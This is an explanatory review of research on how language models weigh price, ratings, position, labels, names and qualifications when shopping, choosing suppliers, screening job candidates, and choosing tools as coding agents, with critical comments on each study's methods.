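If a lamp with 4.5 stars cost $30, GPT-4.1 would choose the same lamp with 4.6 stars until its price reached about $50. Gemini would switch to the lower-rated lamp when the higher-rated one reached about $38. A buyer who sees 4.5 and 4.6 stars as practically the same would overpay with either model, and by more with GPT-4.1.

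The largest figures are the least certain because about two-thirds of the random prices stayed within roughly a third of the original price. A figure such as +113 percent therefore depends heavily on the regression having the right functional form.

For a product with a small market share, a 1 percent price rise cut the chance that the models would buy it by about 1.6 to 2.2 percent. Allouah and colleagues note that this is broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands. So the models don't seem unusually sensitive or insensitive to price when products differ in many ways at once.

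### Why price takes over when ratings are equal

When Cherep and colleagues repeated their experiment with pairs of products that had identical ratings, the effect of a lower price exceeded 50 points in 12 of the 17 models. For Llama 4 Maverick it was 93 points, so the model took the cheaper product almost every time.

Price has a larger measured effect when ratings are equal, and some of that increase would occur even if the model's weight on price stayed the same. When ratings differ, the cheaper product sometimes loses because its rating is worse, which can't happen when ratings are equal.

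In a separate set of pairs with a wider range of prices, the researchers found that being cheaper helped a product, but being much cheaper added little. A fixed weight doesn't fully explain this, because it implies that a big saving should count for much more than a small one. The researchers suggest that the models apply something like an ordered set of rules, comparing ratings first and turning to price if the ratings don't decide the choice.

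Allouah and colleagues showed models eight listings in a mock store that were identical except that one cost 1 percent less. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper listing 99.5 percent of the time. The price weight estimated from its ordinary choices would predict only about 13 percent, barely more than the 12.5 percent expected from chance. A rule of choosing the cheapest of otherwise equal products describes this behaviour much better than a gradual trade-off does.

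That rule is obviously right for identical listings, but the products in Cherep's pairs were different headphones or lamps with the same score. A model that applies the rule to them treats equal ratings as equal quality. This is risky when one of the scores rests on very few reviews, like that of the headphones in the researchers' sample transcript, which had a 70 percent rating from two customers.

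The sequence of rules is not strict, and not every model follows it. A lower price still had some effect in most models when ratings could differ. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant price effect even when ratings were equal. The researchers also had trouble finding the full sequence in the agents' written reasoning.

The equal-rating pairs may also have had larger price gaps than the original pairs, because they could be up to ten places apart when sorted by price, while the original pairs were neighbours. This is a smaller problem with the comparison, and it probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the size of the gap seemed to matter little.

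The researchers also checked whether the models were responding to something that accompanied a lower price, such as a plainer design. They altered the pages so that the products had equal ratings and prices. The product that had originally been cheaper then had no significant advantage in any model, so the models were evidently responding to the price itself.

### Position, labels and sales talk

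The order in which a model views products can outweigh every other factor. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product it viewed first by 89 points, which explains why rating and price had no visible effect on its choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second product by 35 points. Order often affected larger models less, but it could still break a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no order effect in the original trials, yet it favoured the second product by 47 points when ratings and prices were equal.

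In the mock store, all three models favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues supplied the same information as a plain text list, so the screenshot didn't cause the effect. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened some of Gemini's preferences.

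These are tendencies in the models rather than guesses about anyone's priorities, and they have large effects. Placement in the top row influenced Claude's choices three times as much as an extra tenth of a star in a product's rating.

Promotional text is harder to judge. Cherep and colleagues tested ten different lines. The largest effect came from a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and "This product is a best seller!" The researchers class all of these as nudges, but a free second item is a real saving, and a recommendation from a respected reviewer is evidence of quality if it is true. It is worrying, though, that the models gave these lines so much weight when they could not check them within the task.

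In a mock store, an "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model, although the researchers had assigned the label at random. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance from 10 percent to about 8 or 9 percent.

Sellers can also gain from rewording a product's title. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the sales figures for one product and its competitors and asked it to improve the product's title without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. That rewrite added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front.

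Models can also favor a retailer because of its name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models were offered the same product at the same price from different online retailers. In one set of results, Best Buy won 51 percent of its comparisons for groceries and 97 percent for electronics. This looks like sensible use of background knowledge, since Best Buy is an electronics chain. It also means that a little-known retailer can lose a sale despite offering the same deal.

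### What happens when the user states a priority

A good default should give way when the user says what matters. In most of these experiments it did, but often too completely.

Cherep and colleagues gave six of the models they tested a one-sentence description of the user. When the description was "The user highly values recommendations from experts", the models followed the promotional text almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. Descriptions that stressed price or ratings had similar effects. The researchers compare this to flipping a switch, because one stated preference suppressed the other attributes instead of adjusting their weights.

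Someone "on a tight budget" might still pay an extra dollar for headphones that are much less likely to break, so that phrase alone doesn't justify always choosing the lowest price. In the hotel experiment, Gemini also chose the cheaper room every time for a student with little money.

The mock store gives a more precise measure of the shift. Two versions of its prompt differed only in the sentence "The user is price sensitive." With that sentence added, the value of a tenth of a star, calculated from the published weights, fell from 39 to 4 percent of the price for Claude, from 68 to 5 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 34 to 2 percent for Gemini. Ratings still had some influence, but the change was drastic given that the user had provided no figure.

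An instruction to focus on price had a weaker effect in a test with real offers. Khan and colleagues used 59,375 snapshots of Amazon products from France, Germany and the United States, each with competing sellers. The prompt gave the model each seller's price, delivery promise and customer feedback and asked it to pick the most suitable one for a client. With no further guidance, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for the most suitable seller "based on price", this rose to 70 percent. An instruction to focus on delivery speed raised the share of choices that went to the fastest seller from 53.9 to 69.3 percent.

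When explicitly asked to choose on price, GPT-4.1 Nano still chose a seller other than the cheapest in 30 percent of cases. These percentages don't measure how much weight the model gives each criterion, because the offers came from a real market in which the cheapest seller may also have the best feedback or the slowest delivery. But the model clearly responded to price here, whereas in Cherep's two-tab task it mostly took whichever product it saw first. A default measured in one format may not carry over to another, even for the same model.

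It seems easier to tell a model what to prioritise than what to ignore. The instruction about position failed, and Khan and colleagues found that asking models to disregard their preconceptions about news outlets did little to change which articles they selected. But when Cherep and colleagues said that the user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts", the effect of promotional text almost disappeared. Perhaps models can act more easily on a fact about the user than on a request to be unbiased, which doesn't tell them which of their choices are biased.

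None of these experiments included a specific trade-off, such as "I would pay 10 percent more for an extra half star", so they show that models react to a stated priority, but not that they can apply one accurately.

### Different models, different purchases

The choice of model can affect what gets bought as much as the choice of shop. When Allouah and colleagues showed the same eight fitness watches to three models, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one particular Fitbit 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25 percent of the time. In the Amazon test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B emphasized price more than the other models did, and Mistral-Nemo emphasized customer ratings and feedback more.

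An update can also change what a model buys. During the mock-store study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The toilet paper the model chose most often changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. The model's slight preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top row. A company relying on tests of the preview version would have had outdated results for all of these within weeks.

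Some changes are improvements. In 64 percent of trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the listing that was 1 percent cheaper, compared with 21 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may therefore behave more sensibly than the ones in these studies, all of which date from 2025 or earlier. A figure such as GPT-4.1's 67 percent is not a reliable guide to what a current model would pay.

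### Local shops, privacy and emissions

Buyers care about some attributes for reasons other than product quality. In their audit of 30 everyday tasks, Arunasalam and colleagues had six models and 100 Americans make three choices involving such attributes.

In one choice between fruit baskets, Claude always paid $50 at a farmers' market rather than $45 at a chain store. When the researchers raised the market's price to $55, no model ever chose it. Claude would therefore pay at least $5 but less than $10 extra to buy locally, which is a more useful description than "Claude prefers local shops".

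Another task offered a pack of batteries for $12.50 from a retailer that sells customer data, or for $15 from one that doesn't. All six models always paid the extra 20 percent, compared with 70 percent of the people. Five of these models had almost never paid 11 percent more to support a farmers' market, so whether they spent more of the user's money depended on which value it supported.

The prompt may have favored the more expensive retailer by describing it as "more privacy-protective" and listing it first. The recommendation might be different if the same fact appeared only deep in a privacy policy.

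The third choice was between four return flights from New York to Los Angeles. The cleanest produced 410 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about 9 percent less than the cheapest, and cost more. Given the same request every time, Claude and Llama 3.1 chose the cleanest flight about half the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o chose it no more than 17 percent of the time, and Llama 2 and Gemini never chose it. Among the people, 28 percent chose it.

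The researchers acknowledge that some of the people may have given the answer that seemed most ethical. The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024, and the main responses come from August and September 2024. The difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on the flights shows how much such a preference can change between versions, so we can't use these results to predict what today's models would choose.

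### Choosing suppliers for a business

The closest evidence on business suppliers comes from a simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted for 50 companies that needed goods moved by truck. Each day for 30 days, each company ranked three carriers from a list of up to 20 showing each carrier's price, reliability or customer rating, capacity and degree of specialisation.

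This simulation doesn't measure defaults, because every company had a stated priority. Ten put cost first, ten put reliability first, and others favoured capacity or specialisation. The remaining ten had the instruction "balanced (weigh all factors evenly)", which is itself a criterion and not a neutral baseline, because a company that states no priority hasn't asked for equal weights. The instruction also leaves open how many dollars a tenth of a point of customer rating is worth.

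In the simulation, the models reacted strongly to a stated priority. In the last week of one run with OpenAI's model, companies that put cost first paid an average of 0.50 per unit of freight, and their carriers had an average reliability of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Companies that put reliability first paid an average of 1.48 per unit, and their carriers had an average reliability of 0.88.

In the simulation, a delivered load was worth 1.2 per unit to the company, so paying 1.48 meant a loss of 0.28, almost as much as the 0.30 cost of not shipping the load at all. The model couldn't have calculated this because its prompt didn't include the value of a delivery. A real procurement request is likely to leave out the same information, and "reliability first" was not enough to replace it.

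The simulation also can't show whether the extra reliability was worth buying, because Ezaki and colleagues designed it so that reliability affected the reviews but never whether a load arrived. This was reasonable for a study of how customers crowd together, but it removes the main reason a business would pay for a reliable supplier.

On the first day, models from all three developers favoured the same carrier when they faced the same market, and in some runs it received up to 76 percent of the requests. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers with an established record, so it was a sensible choice for any one company. But it couldn't serve them all, and prices rose as companies competed for space. In the main condition, the average price paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 over the month. When the platform showed how much capacity each carrier had left, the companies spread out across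 carriers and their average gain per load roughly doubled.

None of the studies described here directly tests how a model weighs cost against safety or reliability when a company asks for a supplier and states no priority. The shopping results don't show whether a model would treat a supplier's on-time record like a star rating. A late delivery can stop a factory and an unsafe part can injure someone, and a model might treat those risks very differently from the risk of buying a disappointing pair of headphones. A direct test would vary price, punctuality and safety record independently across invented suppliers, and compare the model's choices when the request names no priority with its choices when the request gives the cost of a late delivery.

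## What counts most when models rank job candidates

In the most detailed test of how a model weighs job candidates, too little experience counted against candidates more than anything else. Having no track record on the hiring platform hurt them more than knowing the wrong technology, although the client had never mentioned a track record.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by researchers at Malt, a European marketplace where companies hire freelancers. They invented 10,800 web developers, using a factorial design to vary experience, skills, daily rate, working arrangements, past employers, education, platform reputation and first name. They then paired every profile with each of 16 invented project briefs, which made 172,800 combinations.

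Each brief offered €400 a day for six months and listed five years of experience and Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript on servers. The briefs differed in the size of the client company, the recruiter's first name, and whether the work was full-time and on site. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that the marketplace used, rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 and gave a short reason. The researchers ran each combination three times, and the score changed between runs in 2.48 percent of cases.

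They then used linear regression to estimate how much each difference changed the score relative to a reference candidate, a European man with a master's degree who met every requirement, asked for €400 and had a strong reputation on the platform. The average score across all profiles was 6.5.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 1 year of experience instead of 5 | −2.25 |
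| No completed projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.2 |
| Knows Angular, a more distant skill, instead of Node.js | −0.7 |
| Only one completed project | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Knows NestJS, a close substitute, instead of Node.js | −0.3 |
| Prefers part-time work when the job is full-time | −0.09* |
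| 9 years of experience instead of 5 | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |

An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In this task, the model scored candidates almost exactly as if it were adding up points for each attribute. A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90 percent of the variation in the scores, and a more flexible method explained only 93 percent.

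The briefs gave the requirements but not their relative importance, so the model chose these weights itself. Suppose two freelancers apply for a Node.js project. One knows Node.js but is new to the platform, and the other has an excellent reputation there but knows Angular instead. The newcomer loses 1.2 points and the Angular developer loses 0.7, so the model ranks the Angular developer higher. A client with an urgent project might well prefer the newcomer. The weights also disadvantage newcomers in general, since they need a first project to build a reputation.

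The model also determined how strict the requirements were. The researchers treated five years as the minimum, but their sample brief describes it as "preferred". A client who meant "preferred" literally might be surprised that having less than five years counted against a candidate over three times as much as a distant skill.

However, that comparison depends on the values the researchers chose. One year is much less than five, while Angular and Node.js both use JavaScript. A developer who had never used JavaScript would presumably have lost more than 0.7 points. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with writers of search-optimised web content and found that skills counted for much more. They acknowledge that their choice of skills may be part of the reason.

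Some weights changed with the brief in ways that seem to reflect the client's likely needs. Skills, experience and reputation counted for more when the work was remote, perhaps because a client can't easily supervise a remote freelancer. Other changes are harder to defend. The model penalised unusual rates more heavily when the client was a large company, even though large companies usually have more flexible budgets.

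### Why a cheaper freelancer scored lower

A freelancer who asked for €300 a day scored about half a point lower than one who asked for the full €400. Over a six-month full-time project, about 130 working days, the cheaper freelancer would save the client around €13,000. Asking for the lower rate reduced the score about as much as wanting to work from home when the job was in an office.

One of its explanations was that a rate below the offer "may indicate limited experience", which is a strange inference because every profile stated the freelancer's experience. A low rate could still mean poor work, even from an experienced freelancer. But Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it could also come from someone who needs work quickly or wants to win a first client. A newcomer who cuts their rate to make up for having no reputation would lose points both for that and for the low rate.

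The wording of the task may explain part of the penalty. The task was to estimate how likely the freelancer was to be hired, not how good a choice the freelancer would be. If real clients distrust low rates, the score could be an accurate prediction and still be bad advice for a client who would be glad to save the money. The experiment has no data on real clients' choices, so it can't show whether the prediction is accurate. A model's stated reasons also may not be what determined its score.

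It was unclear from the brief whether "€400 a day" was a fixed price, a target or the most the client would pay. Adding a sentence such as "we would welcome a lower rate" might remove the penalty, but the researchers didn't test this.

In the shopping experiments, most models bought the cheaper of two equally rated products. Freelancers, however, scored highest when they charged the client's stated rate, and lower when they charged more or less. A company therefore can't assume that a model that picks cheaper headphones will also pick cheaper freelancers.

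### Gender and ethnicity

Names that suggested a European woman or an Arab man changed the average score for developers by no more than 0.002 points. An average change near zero can hide differences that cancel out, so Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated whether each attribute counted differently for each group.

An Arab man who matched the brief perfectly scored 0.026 points lower than an otherwise identical European man. Lack of experience lowered the Arab man's score by 0.071 points less than it lowered the European man's, so with one year of experience he scored 0.045 points higher. Having no reputation lowered his score by 0.068 points more, so with experience but no reputation he scored 0.094 points lower. Across all the profiles, these differences nearly cancelled out.

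A low rate lowered women's scores more than men's, while a high rate and a lack of experience lowered them less. The researchers conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That seems too strong, because a difference of 0.068 points is only about 6 percent of the penalty for having no reputation. The uncertainty estimates also rest on just 16 briefs, so differences this small are hard to trust. They could still change who is shortlisted when many candidates have nearly the same score.

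The near-zero averages did not hold for the web writers. Among them, the same model gave women significantly lower scores on average and Arab men slightly higher ones.

Results from one model don't carry over to others. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, approved applicants with typically white names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured the Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations, but they tested only one older model.

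In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) stated each applicant's race and gender outright. On average, 18 models rated Black applicants for an operations job 1.14 points higher than white applicants on a 100-point scale, and women 0.37 points higher than men.

Such explicit labels may produce unusually careful answers. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) found that models that rated marginalised groups favourably in descriptions of this kind still gave stereotyped answers in a separate question-answering test. They suspect that words such as "trans" trigger behaviour learned in post-training. But explicit labels can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues used only names, and most of the newer models they tested leaned the same way.

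### Scoring, ranking and shortlisting

Employers often compare candidates with each other, which can change what counts. Hoffmann and colleagues also had Gemini rank random groups of three developers. Skills became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation counted for much less. Education, past employers and the gender or ethnicity suggested by a name all made up more of the total weight.

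The researchers suggest that minor attributes help the model separate similar candidates. This could explain close contests, but random groups of three will often differ in experience or skills, so it is probably not the whole explanation. The comparison also ignores whether each effect was positive or negative, so it shows that names counted for more in rankings but not whom they helped. The paper's appendix prints the scoring prompt where the ranking prompt should be, which makes the result hard to check.

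*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a hiring audit, tested newer models and more ways of asking. The researchers wrote 14 job descriptions based on Indian recruitment material, for roles from software engineer to surgeon. For each job, they used a model to write one résumé with all the required qualifications, then made 14 variants of it by removing up to three of those qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones from the job description. Four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, assessed the 210 résumés.

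When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but some of the misses may have been ties, which the models could also declare.

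In lists of four résumés, the strongest did best when it was listed last and worse the closer it was to the top. But in the mock store of Allouah and colleagues, products did better in the top row. An employer therefore can't correct for order with a general rule such as "discount whatever comes first".

Scoring each résumé separately avoids this problem, but a lower score often didn't change the decision. The table shows the effect of removing three required qualifications from a résumé. The cut-off is the score that best separated the résumés each model would shortlist from those it would reject.

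| Model | Jobs where the score fell | Jobs where the model shortlisted the résumé less often | Cut-off out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 73 |

For one software job, removing the three required qualifications from a résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. An employer who asked only for a yes or no would not learn from the answer that any qualifications were missing.

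The models were even less likely to change their decisions when a résumé gained preferred qualifications. Roy and colleagues count this as a weakness of yes-or-no answers, but leaving the decision unchanged may often be correct, because a résumé that meets every requirement should already be on the shortlist. Keeping a candidate who lacks three requirements is a clearer mistake.

The cut-offs also differ between models, so the same score can lead to different decisions. A résumé with 60 points would usually make the shortlist with MiniMax-M3 or Nemotron-3-Ultra but not with the other two. Even for a single model, the cut-off predicted decisions imperfectly. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its accuracy was about 78 percent, the average of its accuracy on shortlisted résumés and on rejected ones.

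*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reports that when five models estimated salaries, suggested job titles and wrote short rationales for matched résumés, the apparent bias differed between these outputs.

### Whether all listed qualifications count equally

A job description usually lists its requirements without saying which matters most. To find out whether models weigh them equally, Roy and colleagues estimated how much each of three required qualifications changed a candidate's score. They ruled out equal effects in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model. For the preferred qualifications, they ruled out equal effects in 27.

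The same test on shortlist decisions found unequal effects in only 15 combinations for required qualifications and one for preferred qualifications. Unequal weights are harder to detect in these decisions because a yes or no contains less information than a score, so the lower counts don't show that the models weighed qualifications more evenly when they made decisions.

The next table shows how many points out of 100 a résumé gained or lost when one requirement was missing.

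| Job and missing requirement | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer: connecting programs (REST APIs) | −1.7 | −5.5 | −3.8 | −10.7 |
| Software engineer: automated testing | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.7 | −3.7 |
| Software engineer: databases (SQL) | −7.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −19.6 |
| Hospital manager: operational reporting | −5.0 | −11.6 | −11.4 | −14.5 |
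| Hospital manager: workflow coordination | −6.7 | −4.8 | −7.8 | −1.3 |
| Hospital manager: quality and safety | −3.5 | −5.5 | −0.3 | −9.2 |

For the hospital manager job, workflow coordination was the requirement that counted most in MiniMax-M3's ranking and least in GPT-OSS-120B's. Quality and safety processes barely affected Nemotron-3-Ultra's score. A hospital that switched models would therefore change which requirements count most, even if its job description stayed the same.

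Unequal weights aren't necessarily wrong. An engineer can probably learn to write automated tests faster than to design databases, and an employer might agree that SQL matters more. But if "required" has its usual meaning, a candidate who lacks any of the three should fail, not just lose points.

A small deduction may also mean that the model didn't notice the missing qualification. When Roy and colleagues removed three qualifications and asked the models to check the full list one by one, MiniMax-M3 recognised only 26 percent of the missing ones, compared with 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MiniMax-M3's low weights could therefore reflect missed gaps more than leniency about the job's requirements. Each job also had only one original résumé, so some of the differences may come from how clearly that résumé presented each skill.

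Models can also reward qualifications that the job description does not list. In Chupilkin's hiring test, every applicant had eight years of relevant experience, strong performance reviews and every essential skill in the job description. A university degree raised the rating by an average of 2.13 points out of 100, and the effect was positive in all 18 models. The average rating was already 94.68, which left little room for a larger effect.

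*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that models consistently preferred résumés they had written themselves over those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. Employers are unlikely to ask for this criterion, and it favors applicants who happen to use the same model as the company.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) sets out two conditions for a sound screening process: relevant qualifications must affect the result, and irrelevant characteristics must not. A model that prefers its own writing clearly fails the second condition. The conditions are less useful for judging the weights in the table, because a model could meet both and still value SQL twice as much as the employer does.

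### Comparisons with human recruiters

It is still unclear whether these weights resemble those of recruiters. Hoffmann and colleagues did not collect human ratings, but they describe a way to do so. Recruiters would rate the same profiles, knowing they were invented, and would then receive recommendations of real freelancers based on their ratings, which would give them a reason to answer honestly. Until someone runs that study, the Malt results describe one older model, working in French, in two occupations.

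Weeber and colleagues gave the same hiring task to models and to 548 American adults, not recruiters. On a five-point scale, a degree raised the people's willingness to hire an applicant by 1.09 points. For five of the six models trained to follow instructions, the increase was between 0.78 and 1.22 points. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the degree was the only real qualification in the descriptions. They gave no work experience or skills, and apart from the job they were applying for, the applicants differed only in education, gender, race and political registration.

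*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) compared choices instead of weights. Abril, Rangel and Zanoni asked 277 recruiters in Ecuador to choose between two candidates for each of ten jobs, and gave GPT-4o mini the same pairs. They then measured how closely each recruiter's choices matched those of a typical AI recruiter. The spread of results was closest to a mixture of 89 percent random choices and 11 percent AI choices.

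The two candidates had roughly the same education and experience, so many of the choices were close to ties, and different recruiters may have settled them by different criteria rather than at random. The result suggests that there may be no single set of "recruiter weights" for a model to match.

Researchers can measure how much weight recruiters give each part of a candidate's profile with the same methods they use on models. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, chose between pairs of invented candidates. The experiment tested only people, and none of the studies described here estimates both recruiters' and a model's weights from the same profiles.

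Close agreement with human recruiters would not settle which weights a model should use. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies in which applicants with typically white names received 1.6 percentage points more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with typically Black names. A model that faithfully copied those recruiters would reproduce this gap.

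## What coding agents choose when only the feature is specified

A coding agent is a language model running in a program that lets it edit files and run commands. A programmer who tells one to "add caching" gives even less guidance than a job description does, but the agent still has to write working code. A cache stores a result so that the software doesn't have to compute or fetch it again, and there are many ways to add one.

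A coding agent asked only to add a cache must choose whether to write it or install an existing tool, whether to keep the design simple or prepare for a hundred times more traffic, and whether to finish quickly or take more care over code that someone else will have to change later. If the cache stores the results of login checks, the agent must also choose between convenience and security, because a stored result may let in someone whose access has just ended. The programmer may learn of these choices only by reading the code, whereas a shopping assistant names the product it picked.

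### Writing the code or adopting a tool

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) measured which tools Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chooses when the prompt names none. They did the study for Amplifying, a firm that studies which tools coding agents use. The 100 prompts covered 20 categories and included "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". The researchers ran them on four new software projects, resetting the project after each prompt. Three models produced 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 contained an identifiable main choice.

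Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the test with two newer models. The table shows the percentage of each model's choices in which it wrote its own code.

| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| Caching | 0 | 27 | 33 | 46 | 57 |
| Error monitoring and logging | 12 | 24 | 32 | 35 | 42 |
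| Forms and validation | 18 | 15 | 27 | 59 | 48 |
| Login systems | 52 | 50 | 42 | 50 | 64 |
| Email | 32 | 15 | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| Feature flags (switches that turn features on or off) | 66 | 64 | 78 | 75 | 71 |

The increase holds in only some categories, although Amplifying says it holds category by category. Caching and monitoring rose with every model, but feature flags and email ended close to where they started. The figures for single categories are also based on few answers. Fable 5's 57 percent for caching, for example, is 16 choices out of 28.

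The overall increase seems real. The count excluded responses in which a model asked a question or requested permission instead of choosing, which the older models did more often. But custom code also rose as a share of all responses, from 10.4 percent for the three older models to 20.1 percent for Fable 5. Changes to Claude Code itself may have contributed, because the firm tested the older models in February and Opus 4.8 in June.

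Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in the same month, made very similar decisions. Across 248 prompts, they agreed 95 percent of the time on whether to write the code or adopt a tool, and 80 percent of the time on the exact tool. Each wrote its own code about a fifth of the time, so independent decisions would have matched on the first question only about two-thirds of the time. Amplifying concludes that the tendency to write code instead of adopting a tool is characteristic of a generation of models. That is plausible, but two models from one developer are weak evidence, and their training may have much more in common than the date the data ends.

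#### "Build, not buy"

The February study's headline finding was that "agents build, not buy", while the July report describes the same data as showing "a model that buys". The models chose custom code 12 percent of the time and an existing tool 88 percent of the time. Custom code was still the most common single answer, with 252 choices compared with 152 for GitHub Actions, the most popular tool, but it could be chosen in any category, while GitHub Actions was an option in only one.

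The July description is therefore more accurate, although "buys" is also misleading because many of the chosen tools, such as the PostgreSQL database, are free. Even Fable 5, which the July report presents as a builder, chose an existing tool nearly 79 percent of the time.

Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make software tools, so it has a commercial interest in dramatic findings about what agents choose. This is more reason to doubt its headlines than its counts, since the firm says anyone can regenerate its figures from the raw results. Claude Code itself extracted the choices from the responses, which is one weakness of the counts. When Ong and Vikati checked 50 responses labelled as custom code, about 80 percent clearly were, so the true February share of custom code may be nearer 10 percent.

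The overall percentage also depends on what the researchers ask. "Add feature flags" leaves room for custom code, but a question about which feature flag service to use does not. Fable 5 answered that question with PostHog all nine times. A figure such as 21.4 percent is useful for comparing models on identical prompts, but it doesn't estimate how often agents write their own code in everyday work.

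#### Claude Code and Codex

Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compares Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. Across 12 categories, Claude Code wrote its own code in 33 percent of its choices and Codex in 28 percent. In the 20-category test, the rate for Opus 4.6 was only 13.7 percent, so the rate depends heavily on which categories are tested.

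The two agents' most common answer was the same in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. They disagreed more about particular products. Claude Code chose Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in 63 percent of the relevant responses, compared with 13 percent for Codex. Codex chose the feature flag service Statsig 27 percent of the time, and Claude Code never did.

Anthropic owns Bun and OpenAI owns Statsig, which could explain the pattern, but Amplifying cautions that differences in training data or documentation could also produce it. The Bun figures also come from only 30 responses per agent.

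### When a hand-written cache is right

The caching answers show what a model has to assume to choose. One of the test projects was a Python service with job listings. Asked to "add caching", Sonnet 4.5 planned to use Redis, a separate program that stores data where several processes (running copies of a program) can share it. Fable 5 wrote a small cache in the service's own memory, where entries expired after 30 seconds by default. It explained that the project had no Redis or database and that an in-memory cache was the right fit for a single process.

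If there is only one process, Fable 5's answer is good. Every request uses the same cache, and reading from memory is faster than contacting another program. The owner doesn't have to run an extra server or open a new account. If traffic is low, losing the cache in a restart causes only a few slow requests.

Suppose the service grows to four processes, each with its own cache. It may then compute the same result four times every 30 seconds instead of once. Worse, when someone corrects a job listing, the process that handles the correction can clear its own copy, but the other three may keep showing the old listing until their copies expire. If all four had a copy and requests are spread evenly, three out of four readers will at first see the old version. That hardly matters for a job listing, but it could be serious for an account balance or a permission that someone has just withdrawn.

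The right choice also depends on how likely the project is to grow and how much work a late change would take, and the request "Add caching" specifies neither. In an invented example, Redis takes six hours of work in the first year and the simple cache takes one. If the project outgrows the simple cache, replacing it takes another eight hours. The simple cache then takes less expected work if the probability of outgrowing it is below 62.5 percent, because 1 + 8 × 0.625 = 6. If the problem first appears as a fault that takes 40 hours to find and fix, the threshold falls to 12.5 percent.

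One of a model's choices can undermine the assumption behind another. In the project built with Next.js, a framework for web applications, Fable 5 chose an in-memory cache 60 percent of the time, which is sensible if the application runs as a single process. When asked where to deploy the same project, it always chose Vercel, a hosting service that can run several copies of an application at once. A programmer who accepted both answers could therefore lose that single process.

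Fable 5 named Redis as the eventual replacement in all 16 of its hand-written caches. Overall, it named a replacement, either Redis or another product, in 53 of its 163 custom builds. Amplifying presents these notes to vendors as future sales. They also help the programmer by disclosing an assumption, but only if someone reads them before starting a second process.

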